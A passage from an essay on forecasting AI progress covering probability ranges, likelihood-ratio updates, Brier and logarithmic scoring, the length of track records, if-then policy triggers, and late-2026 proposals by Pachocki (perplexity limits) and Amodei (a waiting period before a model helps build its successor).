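The film forecast could also be given as a range, from about 16%, the average with FutureSearch included, to the optimist's 40%. Critics call ranges evasive, with some reason. Nobody can score "16% to 40%" in the usual way, and a studio that would change its plans only if the chance were above 25% could not use it to decide. A forecaster who gives only a range still has a single number in mind, the probability at which they would be equally willing to bet on either side.

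The defence of ranges is that a single number hides how much evidence lies behind it. A forecaster can give 50% to a fair coin and 50% to a film system they have never heard of, but one demonstration could move the second figure a long way. A range is most useful when people disagree about an input that research could settle, such as how fast total effort on video generation is growing. The forecaster should then publish 24% for scoring and betting, and a range of 16% to 40% to show how far other reasonable choices would move that figure. A range adds nothing if everyone accepts the inputs and only chance remains.

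Sarma and colleagues go further and advise planners to use forecasts of artificial general intelligence to build scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. Governments, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think one unlikely, because the consequences would be serious. The advice suits severe risks better than it suits the film, since a company choosing between two investments has to weigh their probabilities.

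They also argue that an official can learn little from a forecast of 20% about whether a policy would change the figure, and recommend forecasts that depend on a decision. For example, if somebody funded the blind test now, the crowd figure would rise from 26% to 32% and the final forecast from 24% to 27%, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for the test.

### What should change the forecast

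Writing down in advance what would change the forecast makes it harder to explain away news that doesn't fit it. The likelihood ratios below are judgements. Each row starts from a forecast of 24%.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A public system makes a coherent 20-minute film from one prompt, and outsiders repeat it | 3 | 49% |
| Viewers in a blind test rate five-minute, one-prompt scenes as highly as professional ones | 2 | 39% |
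| Film-makers keep one generated clip in five without accepting lower quality | 1.5 | 32% |
| xAI finishes a feature-length *Odyssey* with a human director | 1.1 | 26% |
| Another large developer closes its video service because of the cost of computing | 0.8 | 20% |
| A binding agreement delays every leading developer by six months | 0.7 | 18% |
| No system makes a coherent ten-minute film from one prompt by the end of 2027 | 0.3 | 9% |

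The five-minute scene is a natural milestone because Tianwei Yin, the researcher quoted in Scientific American, expected systems to reach that length before an hour. *Hell Grind* gives a baseline for the share of clips kept. According to Hindustan Times' *This Cannes Film Cost $500,000 to Make. $400,000 Was AI Compute Costs*, the first 25 minutes took 16,181 generations for 253 finished shots, or about 64 per shot. The prompts averaged 3,000 words each, more than eight times what the film question allows for the whole film. One of the makers said, "You can't go into AI and say make me a 95-minute cool video."

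If the same system produced the results in the first two rows, the forecaster shouldn't multiply their ratios, because a system that can sustain 20 minutes can probably sustain five. News that everyone expects should also barely change the forecast. Musk has perhaps a 3% chance of finishing his *Odyssey* this year, so if he misses the deadline, the forecast stays at 24%.

The forecast should also fall if nothing happens. If the chance is the same every month, a year without the film lowers the forecast from 24% to about 13%. If the models are improving and three-quarters of the probability falls in the last 13 months, it drops only to 19%. A forecaster who leaves the figure at 24% until 2028 is in effect becoming more optimistic each month and should have a reason.

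### Scoring a forecast

Two formulas are in common use for checking probabilities against events. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is better in both. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

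| Forecast for the film | Brier, no film | Brier, film | Logarithmic, no film | Logarithmic, film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 24% | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 1.43 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 24%, reporting 24% gives an expected Brier score of 0.18, while reporting 40% gives a worse 0.21.

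The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how heavily they penalize near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. If an event happens, having forecast 0.1% instead of 1% raises the Brier score only from 0.98 to 0.998, but it raises the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. For a forecast of zero, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. When AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters, who had given this a 2.3% chance, received a Brier score of 0.95, while the AI experts, who had given it 8.6%, received 0.84. Their logarithmic scores were 3.8 and 2.5, a relatively larger gap. The logarithmic score is better for rare and important events, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters, but a single careless forecast can ruin a long record.

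### How long a record has to be

The film question will give the forecaster one score, which is almost no evidence of their skill. Suppose someone forecasts 70% on every question. After 20 questions, chance could move the share that came true by about 20 points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to 10 points takes about 80 resolved questions, and narrowing it to 5 takes more than 300.

Showing that one forecaster is better than another takes at least as many questions. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and one person always says 70% while another always says 60%, the first person's Brier score will be lower (better) by 0.01 on average. The difference on any one question has a standard deviation of 0.09, so the gap typically becomes statistically significant only after about 320 questions.

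These figures assume that the questions are independent, but AI questions rarely are. If progress speeds up, most benchmark forecasts made in the same month will be too low at once. The effective number of independent questions is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred forecasts carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

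A forecaster therefore needs short-range questions on many subjects, spread over several years. The record should include the date, the probability, the inputs and the reasons, so that the forecaster can trace a miss to the input that was wrong. Because Cotra published her assumptions, for example, later researchers were able to find the input behind most of her error.

### Acting on triggers instead of dates

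Many decisions can't wait for 300 settled forecasts. The International AI Safety Reports, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may act too late if they wait for strong evidence, but by acting early they risk imposing costly rules that turn out to be useless.

One response is an if-then commitment, in which a company or government promises in advance to take a stated step if a model shows a stated ability. For example, OpenAI's rules require safeguards before it releases a model with High capability in a dangerous field. People have to agree on what the ability is and what should follow, but not on when it will arrive.

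Sarma and colleagues want officials to match each kind of action to its own evidence, with safety measures following demonstrated abilities and help for workers following changes in the labour market. Officials would revise their plans if AI systems independently completed software projects lasting several weeks or automated more than half of AI research. The second trigger could start the same argument as Amodei's claim about 90% of code, because the result depends on what counts as research and who counts it. Triggers therefore need resolution criteria as much as forecasts do.

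Triggers also don't remove the need for forecasts, because responding takes time. Suppose an actors' union needs a year to renegotiate its contracts before one-prompt films arrive, and the length of a coherent AI scene doubles every four months. Going from a 10-minute scene to an 80-minute film takes three doublings, or a year, so the union should start negotiating when scenes reach 10 minutes. If the length doubles every two months, that trigger leaves only six months. On FrontierMath's hardest problems, models probably went from 20% to 80% in under six months, faster than most institutions can respond.

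### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an industry-wide trigger based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the logarithmic score again, applied to predictions of the next token and averaged over a large body of text the model hasn't seen. Perplexity is e raised to that average.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes scores that Pachocki published for OpenAI's models on held-out data from the company's own codebase. If he used natural logarithms, each score converts into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives to the actual next token.

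| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began resolving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki warned that AI might speed up its own development as early as 2027, but he did not name a first limit or a start date, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026).

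Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. A developer can compute it before anyone has built a product or a test of dangerous abilities. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. The article *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, called it a natural metric to track and set limits on.

Its biggest weakness is that it measures only pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, a drawback Pachocki acknowledged in the post, according to Mint's *Explained*. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same on Pachocki's graph although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. METR's time horizon rose from minutes to hours over that period, so a perplexity limit set in 2023 would have missed nearly all of that progress.

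Companies' scores are also hard to compare because each company splits text into tokens differently. If two models have the same total score of 1,000 on a text, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their averages are 1.0 and 0.8. The second looks better although both predicted the text equally well. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's tokens and test data, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested dividing by the number of bytes in future, since that doesn't depend on how a company splits the text. He supported publishing scores, but that doesn't mean he agreed to a limit.

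It is also unclear where a limit should go. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and Pachocki expects small improvements near that score to bring larger gains in ability. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. Perplexity is still useful as a warning sign within one company's series of models, but these objections make it a poor basis for a shared limit on its own. Pachocki did propose using other measurements as well.

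### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei's proposal, published eight days later, would require a company that finished training a leading model to wait before using it to help develop more capable ones. This rule doesn't depend on measuring ability. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He argued that even a short wait would stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help gives this concern some support.

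If a company finished a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of this work for about 11% of the time before its successor, a 60-day wait for about half, and a 90-day wait for about three-quarters. Research could continue with the previous model during the wait. Because the rule doesn't require measuring how much a model has improved, it would treat one that was barely better than the last the same as one that was dangerously better.

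The 14-day rule would exempt alignment, security and safety research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety and that nobody outside can see whether it keeps to the rule. The blog also points out that Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. The 14-day rule is a stronger commitment because it has no such condition, but outsiders would need access to records of what each model worked on to know whether Anthropic had kept it.
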